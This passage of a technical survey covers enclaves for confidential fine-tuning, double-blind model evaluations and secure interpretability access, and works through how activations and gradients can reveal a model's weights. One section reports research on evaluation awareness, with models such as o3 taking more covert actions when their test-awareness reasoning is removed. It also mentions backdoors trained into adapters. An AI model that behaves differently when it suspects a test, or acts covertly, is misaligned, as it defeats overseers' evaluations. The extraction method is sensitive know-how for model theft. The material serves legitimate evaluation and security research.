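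Cloud software therefore tends to forbid such access. Bing, Zhang and Zhang (2026) note in *INTCC* that Confidential Containers, an open-source project for running packaged applications in enclaves, turns off interactive commands in its production settings. The Confidential Computing Consortium also warns that unrestricted debugging tools make it almost impossible to protect a program and its data.

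The difficulty arises only when the people doing the fine-tuning may not see every secret in the enclave. A hospital that fine-tunes an open model on its own records can let its engineers log in, because they can already read the records. If the base model belongs to someone else, the same login would let them copy the weights. If the hospital hires a company to do the work, the company's engineers could copy the records.

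### An untrusted engineer inside the enclave

Bing and colleagues designed INTCC for cases like a hospital hiring outside engineers. The hospital owns the data and distrusts the engineers, and both distrust the cloud provider. The engineers also treat their code and methods as trade secrets, so the hospital cannot simply read everything they type.

The design splits the enclave into a controller, which runs the engineer's scripts and notebooks, and a runtime, which holds the data and does the computing. The enclave hides both parts from the cloud provider, but the data owner has to trust only the runtime, whose software is fixed and measured. The controller can run any code because it never holds the secret data.

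The controller holds handles, which are random identifiers for objects in the runtime. When the engineer's script calls a function on a dataset, a stand-in object in the controller catches the call and sends the runtime the function's name and the relevant handles. The runtime finds the real objects, runs the function, stores the result and sends back a new handle. Ordinary scripts for PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, run without changes, although the numbers they refer to are in the runtime.

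Every object in the runtime has one of five sensitivity labels, from least to most sensitive:

- L (low): may leave the runtime.
- N (noise): needs random noise before release.
- A (aggregation): needs averaging over many records.
- T (transformation): needs masking of names and similar details.
- H (high): raw data, which must stay inside.

An operation's output takes the highest label among its inputs. If a script combines a public table (L) with a patient's record (H), the result is H. Without exceptions, almost everything the engineer computed from the records could not leave the runtime, so the data owner approves in advance certain functions that may lower a label. Bing and colleagues give the examples of a function that adds noise and lowers N to L, and one that masks identifying details in text and lowers T to L. The runtime can send values only through its connection to the controller,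 and only if their label is L. It has no network access and cannot write files to the host.

The rules imply a path like the following for a loss value, though Bing and colleagues do not work through this case. The path assumes that the data owner has also approved a function that averages losses and lowers H to N.

1. A batch of 16 patient records sits in the runtime with label H. The engineer's script holds a handle to it.
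2. The script runs the model on the batch. The runtime computes a loss of 2.31 and labels it H, because the records are H. The script receives a handle.
3. The engineer tries to print the loss. The runtime checks the label and withholds the number.
4. The engineer calls the averaging function on the last 100 losses. The runtime computes 2.27 and labels it N. The number stays inside.
5. The engineer calls the noise function on the average. The result is 2.30, with label L.
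6. The runtime sends 2.30 to the controller, and the engineer sees it on the screen.
7. The engineer halves the learning rate. The new setting travels into the runtime freely, since it contains nothing secret.

Repeated requests for the same average would let the requester cancel out the noise, so the data owner needs to limit them. Bing and colleagues do not describe such a limit. Under the label rule, the adapter also becomes H after one update, because it then depends on H records. An approved function would have to release it, but Bing and colleagues do not say which function or who would receive the adapter.

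To convince the data owner that the engineer followed the rules, the runtime logs every operation with its labels, whether it used an approved function and whether anything left. At the end, it hashes the log and puts the hash into the chip's attestation report. It also produces a zero-knowledge proof that a log with this hash exists and that every entry in it obeys the label rules. The data owner can check the report and the proof, neither of which reveals the log's contents. The engineer knows which operations the script requested, so they can compute the same hash and detect whether the cloud provider dropped any of them.

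The proof probably adds less than the rest of the design. The measured runtime already blocks forbidden exports and writes the log, so a data owner who distrusted the runtime would have no reason to believe the proof. But the proof provides a second check, by separate code, that the runtime applied the label rules correctly.

### What the INTCC tests measured

Bing and colleagues trained adapters on a server with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100. They compared INTCC with the same job in a single confidential container, so their figures include the overhead of splitting the enclave but not of the enclave itself. With 1,000 examples and a 6.9-billion-weight model, INTCC took about 4.5% longer on each of three datasets. With 10,000 examples, the extra time fell to 0.9% for the same model, 0.81% for an eight-billion-weight Llama model and 0.75% for a Qwen model of the same size. It was higher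 for smaller models, at 1.7% for one billion weights and 2.5% for 160 million.

Much of the extra time doesn't grow in proportion to the amount of training. In one breakdown of 28 extra seconds, passing operations between the two halves took about 18, the proof took 9, and checking the labels took less than a tenth of a second. Bing and colleagues acknowledge that the proof would become a bottleneck if data owners wanted frequent audits or the system ran on many machines.

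The INTCC paper reports that the H100 was attached directly to the virtual machine, but not whether GPU confidential mode was on. If it was off, training data crossed the bus to the GPU unencrypted, and the cloud provider could have read it even if the runtime handled its labels correctly. A deployment would need confidential mode, which can slow adapter training far more than INTCC does.

The security tests covered three kinds of attack. Bing and colleagues first acted as a dishonest engineer and tried to print secret data, save it to a file and send it over the internet. INTCC blocked every attempt. They then requested exact gradients, from which an attacker can sometimes reconstruct training examples, but the runtime released only noisy ones. Finally, they acted as a cloud provider that drops the commands that update the weights to save work, and the hash comparison exposed this. These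 are obvious attacks that the rules block almost by definition. The tests did not include an engineer who tries to smuggle information out through the approved functions, which a patient attacker would probably try first.

On 5,000 text samples, the masking function caught 95.6% of the items it should have masked. If it missed items independently, a text with 20 such items would have about a 60% chance of leaving at least one visible. Bing and colleagues report separate results for events, buildings, places, products and times, but not for people's names. Masking also cannot hide a patient whose illness is rare enough to identify them. The noisy statistics look more useful. When an engineer needed to choose a maximum text length, the noisy 90th percentile was 1,556 tokens and the true one was 1,539, and either would lead to the same setting of 2,048.

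INTCC is designed to guarantee only that the runtime followed the data owner's rules. It does not show that the rules were wise, that an approved function removes what it should, or that the training code is any good. An engineer could still train a backdoor into the adapter. Bing and colleagues also exclude covert channels, such as timing. An engineer might find an operation that runs longer when a record contains a certain word, and learn about the record from the delay. The labels protect the data owner's records. Putting H labels on a secret base model could also keep its weights from the data owner's engineers, but Bing and colleagues did not test that.

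### Commercial services in 2025 and 2026

Most commercial confidential fine-tuning services offer either a fixed job or an open machine. Most also use open base models, so the data is usually the only secret they have to protect.

Tinfoil (2026) launched a service in March 2026 that runs a customer's own software in an enclave with up to eight GPUs. Its best-documented fine-tuning customer is Workshop Labs, which adapts open models to its clients' private data. The clients send encrypted data, the training happens inside the enclave, and the finished weights never leave. Workshop Labs serves the models in the same kind of enclave, which makes this a commercial example of a sealed outcome. Tinfoil removes the operator's remote login and provides a debug mode in a separate, isolated environment. The debug mode helps engineers fix faulty software, but not faults that appear only in the secret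 data. Tinfoil also lets customers keep their code private and publish only its hash in a public log, in which case the customers' clients have to rely on a trusted reviewer.

Phala's training service accepts ordinary scripts for training adapters and for full fine-tuning, on models such as Llama, Mistral and Qwen. It encrypts finished adapters so that only the approved program can recover them. Each run produces a signed manifest that lists the code, data and model used. Customers can give a regulator this manifest instead of the model. Phala advertises "no logs by construction", which protects the training data but presumably leaves engineers without a loss curve unless the approved script releases one. It also says its customers include a medical chatbot, four hospitals and six banks, but it names none of them, so outsiders cannot confirm how much the service is used.

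Phala's *Deploy and Verify GPU TEE* describes enclaves with H200 or B300 GPUs that give customers full control for experiments. This suits a data owner who distrusts only the operator of the machines. It would not protect a second party's secret model, because the customer could copy it.

Services that handle two secrets are harder to find. Microsoft's *Confidential AI* says that data providers can authorise the use of their data for one agreed task, such as fine-tuning a particular model, and use attestation to verify that the data is used only for that task. It suggests adding differential privacy. Tinfoil, a competitor, wrote in spring 2026 that Microsoft's and Google's clouds offered GPU enclaves with only one H100, which would limit customers to fairly small models.

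NVIDIA describes a marketplace that comes closer to the bank's problem, in which a customer leases a pretrained model, supplies its own dataset and places an order. Software inside a confidential virtual machine checks the order, downloads the model and dataset, and starts the training. 0G's *Fine-tuning* describes a related service in which the customer uploads data to one provider's enclave and then deploys the adapter on another provider's GPU. The adapter therefore has to stay encrypted as it moves between providers, and the customer depends on the second enclave as much as on the first.

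## Testing a secret model with secret questions

An outside evaluation can put two parties in much the same position as the bank and the AI company in fine-tuning. The evaluator, perhaps a government safety institute, wants to test a developer's model without showing the developer the questions. The developer wants to allow the test without giving the evaluator the model's weights or the code that runs it. The model only has to answer the questions, so the computation is ordinary inference, and only answers or scores leave the enclave. Trask and colleagues call this a double-blind evaluation.

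Test questions lose their value once they get into training data, because the model may then repeat answers it has already seen. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models. Some questions, such as those about cyberattacks, are also dangerous to circulate. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that evaluators may need to hide their methods too. They cite Volkswagen, whose cars recognised the official emissions test, partly from the position of the steering wheel, and weakened their emission controls the rest of the time. An AI developer would not need such software, because it usually knows when a test is happening and controls the system throughout.

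Bucknall and colleagues use P_M for the information the model owner wants to hide and R_M for the information it needs from the evaluator, with P_E and R_E the same for the evaluator. A mutual privacy problem exists if each side needs something the other wants to hide, so that P_M ∩ R_E and P_E ∩ R_M are both non-empty. For example, the evaluator may need details of the model that the owner keeps secret, while the owner needs assurance that the evaluator is staying within agreed bounds, and the obvious way to get it is to watch the evaluator's secret questions.

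Evaluators now mostly send their questions through an interface the developer runs. The developer may promise not to log them, but the evaluator cannot check. The creators of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private one. Developers rarely accept the opposite arrangement, in which the evaluator runs the model. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading model's weights unencrypted to protect a benchmark.

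A trusted host can also run the test. *AITE*, a programme that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started in July 2026, tests volunteered models on hidden data in an isolated environment. This is simpler than an enclave, but both sides have to trust the host.

### Code that neither side can read in full

A confidential inference service solves part of the problem, because each side can check a public program before sending it any secrets. Trask and colleagues illustrate this with two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. One launches an enclave with a short open-source program that compares two numbers, reports the result and deletes everything. Both read the program, check its measurement and send in their balances.

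An evaluation is harder because some of the code is secret as well. The developer's inference code may contain trade secrets, and the evaluator's scoring code may reveal what the test is meant to detect. The generic loader that Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose would keep a model's architecture in an encrypted file, but a developer's inference code may not fit into a generic program, and the loader would not hide the scoring code. Each side would therefore have to put its secret into an enclave alongside code it cannot read, and that code might copy the secret out.

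Trask and colleagues' solution relies on secret code usually being made of ordinary pieces. Inference code written in PyTorch is a long series of calls to public functions, such as one that adds two matrices, and the developer needs to hide only how it combines them. So the developer and the evaluator agree on a list of functions, none of which can send data over the network or write it anywhere from which it could leave the enclave. The enclave accepts hidden code only if it calls nothing else. The evaluator sees the developer's code with some parts blacked out, and an attested statement that those parts use only listed functions. The evaluator can hide parts of its own code in the same way.

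PySyft, open-source software from the non-profit OpenMined, manages the process, and a companion library, syft-restrict, checks the hidden parts. An evaluation has seven steps.

1. The developer prepares its weights and inference code, and the evaluator prepares its questions and evaluation code.
2. One of them launches and pays for the enclave. That party can switch it off but gets no other privileges.
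3. Both check the enclave's attestation.
4. Either side can upload a mock, a fake version of its model or questions in the same format, so that the other can try out its code.
5. Both upload their real files and code, with the secret parts of the code blacked out.
6. Each reads the other's visible code, checks the statement about the hidden parts, and approves or refuses.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and sends the result to whichever party or parties they have chosen.

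The list restricts how data can leave, but not what the agreed result contains. If the evaluator's hidden scoring code can access the weights, it could encode part of them in the score using only arithmetic. The size of the result limits how much can leak. A percentage with two decimal places has 10,001 possible values, so it can carry about 13 bits, whereas even a small model's weights take up billions of bytes.

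More detailed test results reveal more about the model. Bucknall and colleagues note that the model's probabilities for each next token give evaluators more reliable statistics from fewer questions, but also let anyone who receives them work out details such as the width of the model's layers. Both sides should therefore read the code that produces the final output, even if they let other parts of the code stay hidden.

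### Getting two organisations to approve a run

OpenMined tried an early version of the process in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the trial used no real secrets. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a biology dataset, stood in for the institute's confidential questions.

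Each organisation ran a server that held its own asset and a mock of it. A researcher wrote the test code using the mocks and submitted it with rules about inputs, outputs and when the code could run. Both organisations reviewed and signed everything. An enclave on Microsoft's cloud, with an AMD processor and an H100, then fetched the model and the five rows, ran the test, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

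The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call, including 1 minute and 11 seconds to move the files, compute and return the result. This proportion is a poor guide to real evaluations, which have far more to compute, but faster hardware would not shorten the other 27 minutes. Participants found the process exposed too much technical detail and wanted something as simple as the padlock icon that browsers show for a secure website.

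The pilot did not hide the model's architecture from the evaluator, which did not matter with GPT-2 but would with a commercial model. Bucknall and colleagues criticise the pilot for this and for covering only benchmark tests. Blacking out code and listing permitted functions deals with the first criticism.

### Linking a score to the model that customers use

A developer could submit a well-behaved model for testing and sell a different one. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that would expose the swap.

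The developer sends the enclave an encrypted model, and the auditor sends encrypted audit code and questions. The enclave runs them in a sandbox, an isolated area that keeps either side's code from interfering with the rest of the program. It then publishes one overall result in a public log, with an attestation that ties the result to the hashes of the model, the audit code and the questions.

When customers later use the model, they connect to an enclave that looks up this record and stops if the model's hash does not match it. Each answer comes with an attestation linking the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit result. A customer who receives a harmful answer could show the attestation to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

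In this design the auditor agrees the audit code and questions with a regulator beforehand, so the regulator can see the test but the developer cannot. This partly answers an objection Bucknall and colleagues discuss, that secret tests escape scrutiny and may be bad. They suggest that an official body could also accredit evaluators.

Secrecy can make a test less effective too. After ARC (now METR), an outside group, tested one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped ARC find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about ARC's approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers can give evaluators more access and information without seeing the tests. Their reply is more convincing for a fixed set of questions, which a developer could train on, than for an open-ended search for problems, where the developer's knowledge of its own model is most useful.

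Schnabl and colleagues tested the idea with an 8-billion-weight Llama model on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which run on CPUs, without a GPU. They compressed the weights to 4 bits each to fit the model into memory. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered multiple-choice knowledge questions, summaries and real user requests, some of them toxic. They then repeated the tests outside the enclave for comparison.

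| | Enclave, 4 processor cores | No enclave, 4 processor cores | No enclave, L40S GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 4-bit | 4-bit | 16-bit |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers to knowledge questions | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers to user requests | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave reduced speed by only about 10%, but the lack of a GPU made the audit about 110 times slower. An answer of 200 tokens would take nearly two minutes instead of one second. The enclave also doubled the cost because it needed a larger rented machine. Based on Schnabl and colleagues' prices, the audit cost about 48 times as much in the enclave as on a GPU. The 21.7 times they report is the ratio for processors without an enclave. They expected a version on confidential GPUs to have an overhead as low as five times, and later measurements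 on Blackwell GPUs suggest it could be much lower.

Compression is a more serious problem for the audit. The design lets an enclave compress the developer's model and attest that the small version came from the large one, so that an audit of the small version can count for both. But the attestation doesn't prove that the two behave the same way. The compressed Llama was 7.5 percentage points less accurate on knowledge questions than the original. If the questions had tested dangerous knowledge, the compressed model might have passed an audit that the full one would fail.

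The prototype also requires both sides to trust Amazon, which supplies the enclave technology and runs the cloud. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several vendors' hardware, so that each user can choose which attestation to believe. This makes the result harder to forge, but a flaw in any one vendor's enclave would expose the secrets.

### A commercial model on its owner's machines

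The first evaluations with real secrets on both sides came in 2026, when Google let two outside organisations test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of its smaller commercial models. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced them on August 27.

Both evaluations used PySyft. The technical report describes the hardware as a confidential virtual machine in Google's cloud with an Intel processor and one H100. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) went first. It chose questions that no model had processed from a reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. The questions covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. AVERI encrypted the questions, decrypted the answers and had its own staff judge them. Singapore's AI safety institute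 then used a private set of prompts meant to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the answers. AVERI received full answers, not just scores, but this disclosed little, since any paying customer can get answers from the same model. Trask and colleagues published no scores, so the pilot is evidence about the procedure, not the model's safety.

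Google did not manage to apply the list of permitted functions to the whole model. Gemini's inference code uses Google's own functions as well as open-source ones, and replacing them all would have taken too much engineering. AVERI therefore could not inspect some of the code, even indirectly through the list. Google told AVERI this, and AVERI accepted it.

Outsiders also could not fully check the software around the model. Google publishes the source code and expected measurements of the operating system inside the enclave, and outside experts have validated its build process. But each build needs private signing keys, so nobody else can produce an identical copy. Google's services also sign and verify the attestation report.

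Isaac and colleagues describe the privacy of both sides as cryptographically verifiable. This is fair for Google's weights, but AVERI's questions had weaker protection because Google owned the model, ran the cloud, wrote the code that AVERI could not read and verified the attestation. Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud provider would have to collude with the chip maker, but their argument does not cover a provider that supplies code the evaluator cannot read to run inside the enclave. The pilot did reduce the risk of questions accidentally entering training data, a common worry about ordinary testing. An evaluator who suspected Google of wanting the questions would also need someone to check the hidden code.

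### Larger models and official standards

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ran on a single GPU, but Trask and colleagues note that leading models are growing beyond a trillion weights. At one byte per weight, a trillion weights need 1,000 gigabytes of memory, or at least 13 H100s. Trask and colleagues plan to extend the method to clusters of H100s or B200s. Each of the confidential eight-GPU servers that Asad and Grunseid tested has nearly 1,500 gigabytes of GPU memory, so some models of this size might already fit on one machine. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between GPUs in a cluster might leak information about a model.

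Trask and colleagues now see legal agreements and code review, rather than slower computing, as the main obstacle. Google's security, legal and engineering staff all took part in the 2026 pilot. The aim is a standard process that relies on routine checks and needs almost no coordination between the two sides. That would also require agreement on which functions belong on the list, because every change to it means reassessing what hidden code can do.

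They also speculate that enclaves could make it safer to test highly capable models on skills such as hacking. If the model altered its own weights or the surrounding software, the measurement would no longer match and the enclave would stop. But the basic measurement describes the software at launch, so this would work only if the program kept measuring itself during the test and the model could not interfere with those measurements.

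The US government has begun work on common methods. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (March 27, 2026) announced a research agreement between OpenMined and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of NIST that tests AI models. The two organizations will use PySyft to study evaluations in which the data, the model or the benchmark has to stay confidential. NIST expects the results to inform voluntary standards and advice on measuring AI's effects, for instance on workers' productivity. The announcement names no model or developer and requires no company to take part.

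The centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, also has a use for such methods in its own work. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the centre developed with the company Scale AI. The answers could serve harmless or harmful purposes. Scale AI withholds the questions so that models cannot learn them in advance, and it has tested about 30 leading models. An evaluator who sends such questions through developers' ordinary interfaces has to trust every one of those developers not to keep them.

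## Access to model internals for interpretability research

An evaluator who sends secret questions to a secret model learns only its answers. Interpretability researchers also want to know how the model produced them, so they need its activations and gradients, which developers of closed models rarely share.

### What researchers do with activations and gradients

A language model produces a list of activations at every layer for each token it processes. In the examples below, each list has 8,192 numbers, a plausible width for a large model.

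The simplest way to read such a list is a linear probe. A researcher collects activations from two contrasting sets of prompts, for instance real requests and obvious tests, and uses them to train a list p of the same length. To score a new activation x, the probe multiplies matching entries and adds up the products:

s = x₁p₁ + x₂p₂ + … + x₈₁₉₂p₈₁₉₂

A high probe score suggests that the model represents the request as a test. But the probe may have found a pattern that the model never uses, so researchers also try steering, which changes activations while the model runs. They choose a direction v and a strength α, and the next layer receives x + αv instead of the original activation x. If suppressing the pattern changes the model's behaviour, the model probably uses it.

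Gradients show how much an output would change if each activation changed slightly, so a researcher can narrow the search to a few parts of the network without altering thousands one at a time. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) lists the access required for each of several interpretability methods, from probes to the tracing of whole circuits.

Some research needs activations in bulk. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) studies natural language autoencoders, in which one model explains an activation in writing and another tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. The researchers trained them on activations from ten positions in each web document, after cutting documents to 1,024 tokens. If each activation has 8,192 values of 16 bits, a million such documents would yield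 10 million activations from a single layer, or 164 gigabytes.

Most of this work is exploratory. A researcher who finds an odd score will want to look at the activation behind it and write a few lines of code to test a guess, so the program may change several times an hour.

### Why outside evaluators asked for more in 2026

*The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (May 2026) sets out the evaluators' case for access to model internals. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, wrote it with AVERI, one of the two organisations that tested Google's Gemini model in an enclave. Their main concern is evaluation awareness, meaning that a model recognises a test and behaves differently because of it. Several leading models of 2026 speculated in their written reasoning about being tested, according to their system cards (safety reports).

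An experiment by Apollo and OpenAI suggests that a model's reasoning about being tested affects its behaviour. When the researchers removed this reasoning from the transcripts of OpenAI's o3, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The experiment required editing the model's reasoning, which an ordinary customer cannot do.

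Reading a model's reasoning is not enough, because the model may recognise a test without writing so. Anthropic studied its Mythos Preview model with probes and a tool that puts activations into words. It found unwritten signs of evaluation awareness in 6.5% of cases and written ones in 0.8%. In separate work with natural language autoencoders, Anthropic found such signs in 16% of explanations. These rates depend on the tool, and explanations can include claims that the activations do not support. Anthropic also suppressed the internal representations linked to evaluation awareness in two models and saw some increase in certain kinds of misbehaviour. This is stronger evidence because it shows that changing these representations affected what the models did.

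Apollo Research concludes that evaluators should assume evaluation awareness always distorts tests based only on a model's answers. The o3 result is a reason to take the problem seriously, but we can't tell from one model how large the distortion is in others. Outsiders could measure it only with the access Apollo asks for, which includes unedited reasoning, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards and intermediate activations. Apollo also asks for steerable versions of any model that the developer steers in its own tests, and in general for the same access as the developer's internal teams.

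In July, Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argued that testing only the final model is not enough to detect scheming, so outsiders should also examine intermediate versions of the model, its attempts at training tasks and the reward signals it received.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposed three access levels, AL1 to AL3, and matched them to the three standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) adopted the levels for a taskforce at RUSI, a British defence think tank, with support from Google. In both versions each level adds to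 the one before, but the versions differ on what each level includes.

| Level | Charnock and colleagues | Hurel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Answers, unedited reasoning, versions without safety training | Final answers and patterns of refusal |
| AL2, grey-box | Fine-tuning, probabilities of output tokens, results of safety classifiers | Unedited reasoning, fine-tuning, selected activations, limited information about the architecture |
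| AL3, white-box | All activations, gradients and logits, and fine-tuning with a custom measure of error | Weights, architecture, all internal states, and the ability to change them |

An agreement that grants "AL2" access may therefore or may not include activations, and one that grants "AL3" may or may not include the weights. A developer and an evaluator would do better to list the exact signals. The levels also specify little about how long access lasts. Under the Code of Practice, 20 business days is enough for most evaluations, but according to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

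In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use a separate scale of four AI Assurance Levels for how much confidence an audit of a whole company can justify. They place the best current practice at level 1 and consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible.

As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. Developers have reason to be cautious. Hurel and colleagues note that Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, and the complete weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. An enclave could prevent that kind of leak, because the researcher would never hold the weights.

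### Recording inside the enclave

Interpretability tools can work in an enclave if they run inside it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that enclaves disable breakpoints, traces and performance counters, which would otherwise let the host watch a program as it runs. This blocks debugging from outside, but code inside the enclave handles unencrypted numbers and can copy an activation as easily as it can multiply one.

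The standard way to access a model's internals is a hook, a small function that runs whenever the model reaches a certain layer. *vLLM-Lens*, a plugin from the UK's AI Security Institute, adds hooks to the vLLM server. These hooks read or change the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to. Its developers recommend other tools, such as nnsight and TransformerLens, for research that needs more than the residual stream. They ran a complete evaluation on a trillion-weight model in 4 minutes and 26 seconds, using four machines outside an enclave.

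The main difficulty is releasing results from the protected environment, because a finding describes the secret model and often consists of numbers the model computed. INTCC's rule gives a result the label of its most secret input, so almost every finding would have to stay inside unless an approved function released it.

### How activations reveal weights

A text answer releases very little information compared with the model's activations. If a model's vocabulary has 131,072 (2^17) tokens, each token of the answer carries at most 17 bits. One layer's activation for the same token has 8,192 values of 16 bits each, or 131,072 bits (the match with the vocabulary size is a coincidence), which is about 7,700 times as much.

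It also carries information of a more useful kind, because activations are related to the weights by simple equations. Many of the steps inside a layer are linear, which means that they multiply their input by a matrix of weights and do nothing else. Let X be a table of inputs to such a step, with one row per token, let Y be the table of outputs, and let W be the weights. Then

Y = XW

If W has 8,192 rows, then 8,192 independent input rows make X a square matrix that has an inverse, and

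W = X⁻¹Y

For example, suppose a researcher records that the input (1, 1) gives the output (5, 0), and that (1, 2) gives (8, −1). Subtracting the first pair from the second shows that the input (0, 1) would give (3, −1), which is the second row of W. Subtracting that row from (5, 0) gives the first row, (2, 1), so the researcher has recovered all four weights from two pairs.

At full size, the attacker solves 8,192 equations for each column of W, which is routine for a computer. The recorded pairs come from 8,192 tokens, the length of a long article, and take up 268 megabytes, twice the size of W.

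The weights at the two ends of the network are especially exposed. A model first looks up each token in a table with one row of numbers per token, so an evaluator who records activations right after that step gets a row of the table with each new token. The whole table would come to about 2.1 gigabytes. At the other end, the model usually multiplies its last activations by a matrix to produce the logits, so anyone who receives both the activations and the logits can solve for that matrix.

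Gradients can leak weights even faster. For the step Y = XW, the gradient of one output value with respect to the inputs is exactly one column of W, so a single gradient reveals 8,192 weights. The gradient of the model's answer with respect to its input is much safer because it mixes the effects of every layer.

#### What makes recovery harder

In practice an attacker faces several obstacles. The simplest is noise. If the enclave adds random noise to the outputs, X⁻¹Y no longer gives the exact weights. But the attacker can collect n pairs, where n is much larger than 8,192, and choose the W that fits them best. When the inputs vary independently and the attacker knows them exactly,

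typical error in a weight ÷ typical size of a weight ≈ r × √(8,192 / n)

where r is the size of the noise relative to the outputs. With noise as large as the outputs themselves (r = 1), 819,200 tokens would still reveal the weights to within about 10%. That is the length of a few novels. Real activations vary a lot in some directions and little in others, so the attacker would recover some parts of W much later than others.

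Rounding to 16 bits has a similar but smaller effect. It matters most with exactly 8,192 pairs, because inverting a matrix whose rows are nearly dependent can amplify small errors. Extra pairs reduce this problem too.

Nonlinear steps are a more serious obstacle. Between one layer's residual stream and the next, a typical model combines information from different tokens, rescales the numbers and applies nonlinear functions. Y = XW therefore does not hold across the whole layer, even though it holds for steps inside it. *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026), a study of attacks on deep networks, also notes that recovering a deep network is not an ordinary linear regression, even with exact numerical outputs. Several stages of its attack use gradients, hidden activations and the true weights of earlier layers, which an outsider would not have, so it describes the results as assisted extraction.

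Attackers who see only a network's outputs recover less of it. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) measures coverage, which rises as an attack recovers more of the weights that affect the output, and reports values between 71 and 92%. It calls some of the missing weights unreachable, because its method cannot recover them, and others query-intensive, because finding them takes too many queries. An attacker with recordings of every layer's inputs and outputs would have an easier task, because they could train a copy of each layer separately instead of inferring the whole network from its final outputs.

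Withholding a layer's inputs X also helps protect its weights W. Evaluators who see only the outputs Y = XW cannot determine W, because XR and R⁻¹W give the same Y for any invertible matrix R. But one layer's output feeds the next, so the developer also has to withhold recordings from neighbouring points, which circuit tracing needs.

Steering makes it even easier to recover the weights, because the researcher can choose part of the input. Adding 1 to a single position of a linear step's input changes the output by exactly one row of W. If the change is 100 times larger, any added noise is 100 times smaller relative to the resulting change in the output. A system that allows steering therefore needs to limit how strong the steering can be and how precisely researchers can record its immediate effect.

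#### The traffic from 80 layers

Copying out every activation is risky, and it also produces a large amount of data. One activation of 8,192 values takes 16,384 bytes, so 80 layers produce about 1.3 megabytes for each token. A million tokens would produce about 1.3 terabytes of activations, while their text would take about 2 megabytes.

If these copies go through one GPU's encrypted path to the processor, at roughly 10 gigabytes per second, the path can handle about 7,600 tokens per second. That is enough for a model writing one answer, but a busy server may process prompts faster. The volume also helps the developer, because a terabyte of activations would be too large to hide in a table of test scores. Researchers can avoid most of the copying by computing probe scores inside the enclave, since a 16-bit score is 8,192 times smaller than the activation it summarises.

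### Interfaces that expose signals and keep the weights

Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, published the most developed proposal for such work, *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*. The model runs in an enclave, and evaluators reach it through a standard "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface" that exposes signals useful for analysis but not the raw weights. All output passes through an export stage meant to limit how much of the model an evaluator could reconstruct. The proposal also describes three deployment layouts, which divide trust differently among the parties so that more developers might agree to take part. The layout matters because whoever houses the machines has physical access to them.

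A standard interface addresses the problem of unplanned code. The measured program offers a fixed set of operations, such as "record layer 40" or "add this direction at layer 20", and can stay the same for months. The researcher's own code, which changes constantly, runs outside the program and calls these operations. The developer has to review the interface just once, but researchers can do only what it supports.

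*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes the operations as capturing activations, steering, computing gradients with respect to the input, and analysing expert routing, which is how some models divide work among specialised parts. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, whose enclaves Pour Demain used for a feasibility test. Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, a Chinese model with about 744 billion weights, on eight H200 GPUs with the vLLM-Lens hooks attached. It also demonstrated the access rules and export controls from its design.

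The hooks worked, but they slowed the model down. A CUDA graph replays a whole step with one command, which skips the Python code in the hooks, so vLLM-Lens has to turn the graphs off and the CPU goes back to sending each command separately. With the graphs off, GLM-5.1 took 33.4% longer in confidential mode than without it, compared with 6.7% longer for ordinary serving. A fuller set of timings, apparently for another model, separates the causes.

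| Set-up | Without confidential mode | With confidential mode | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vLLM, graphs on | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
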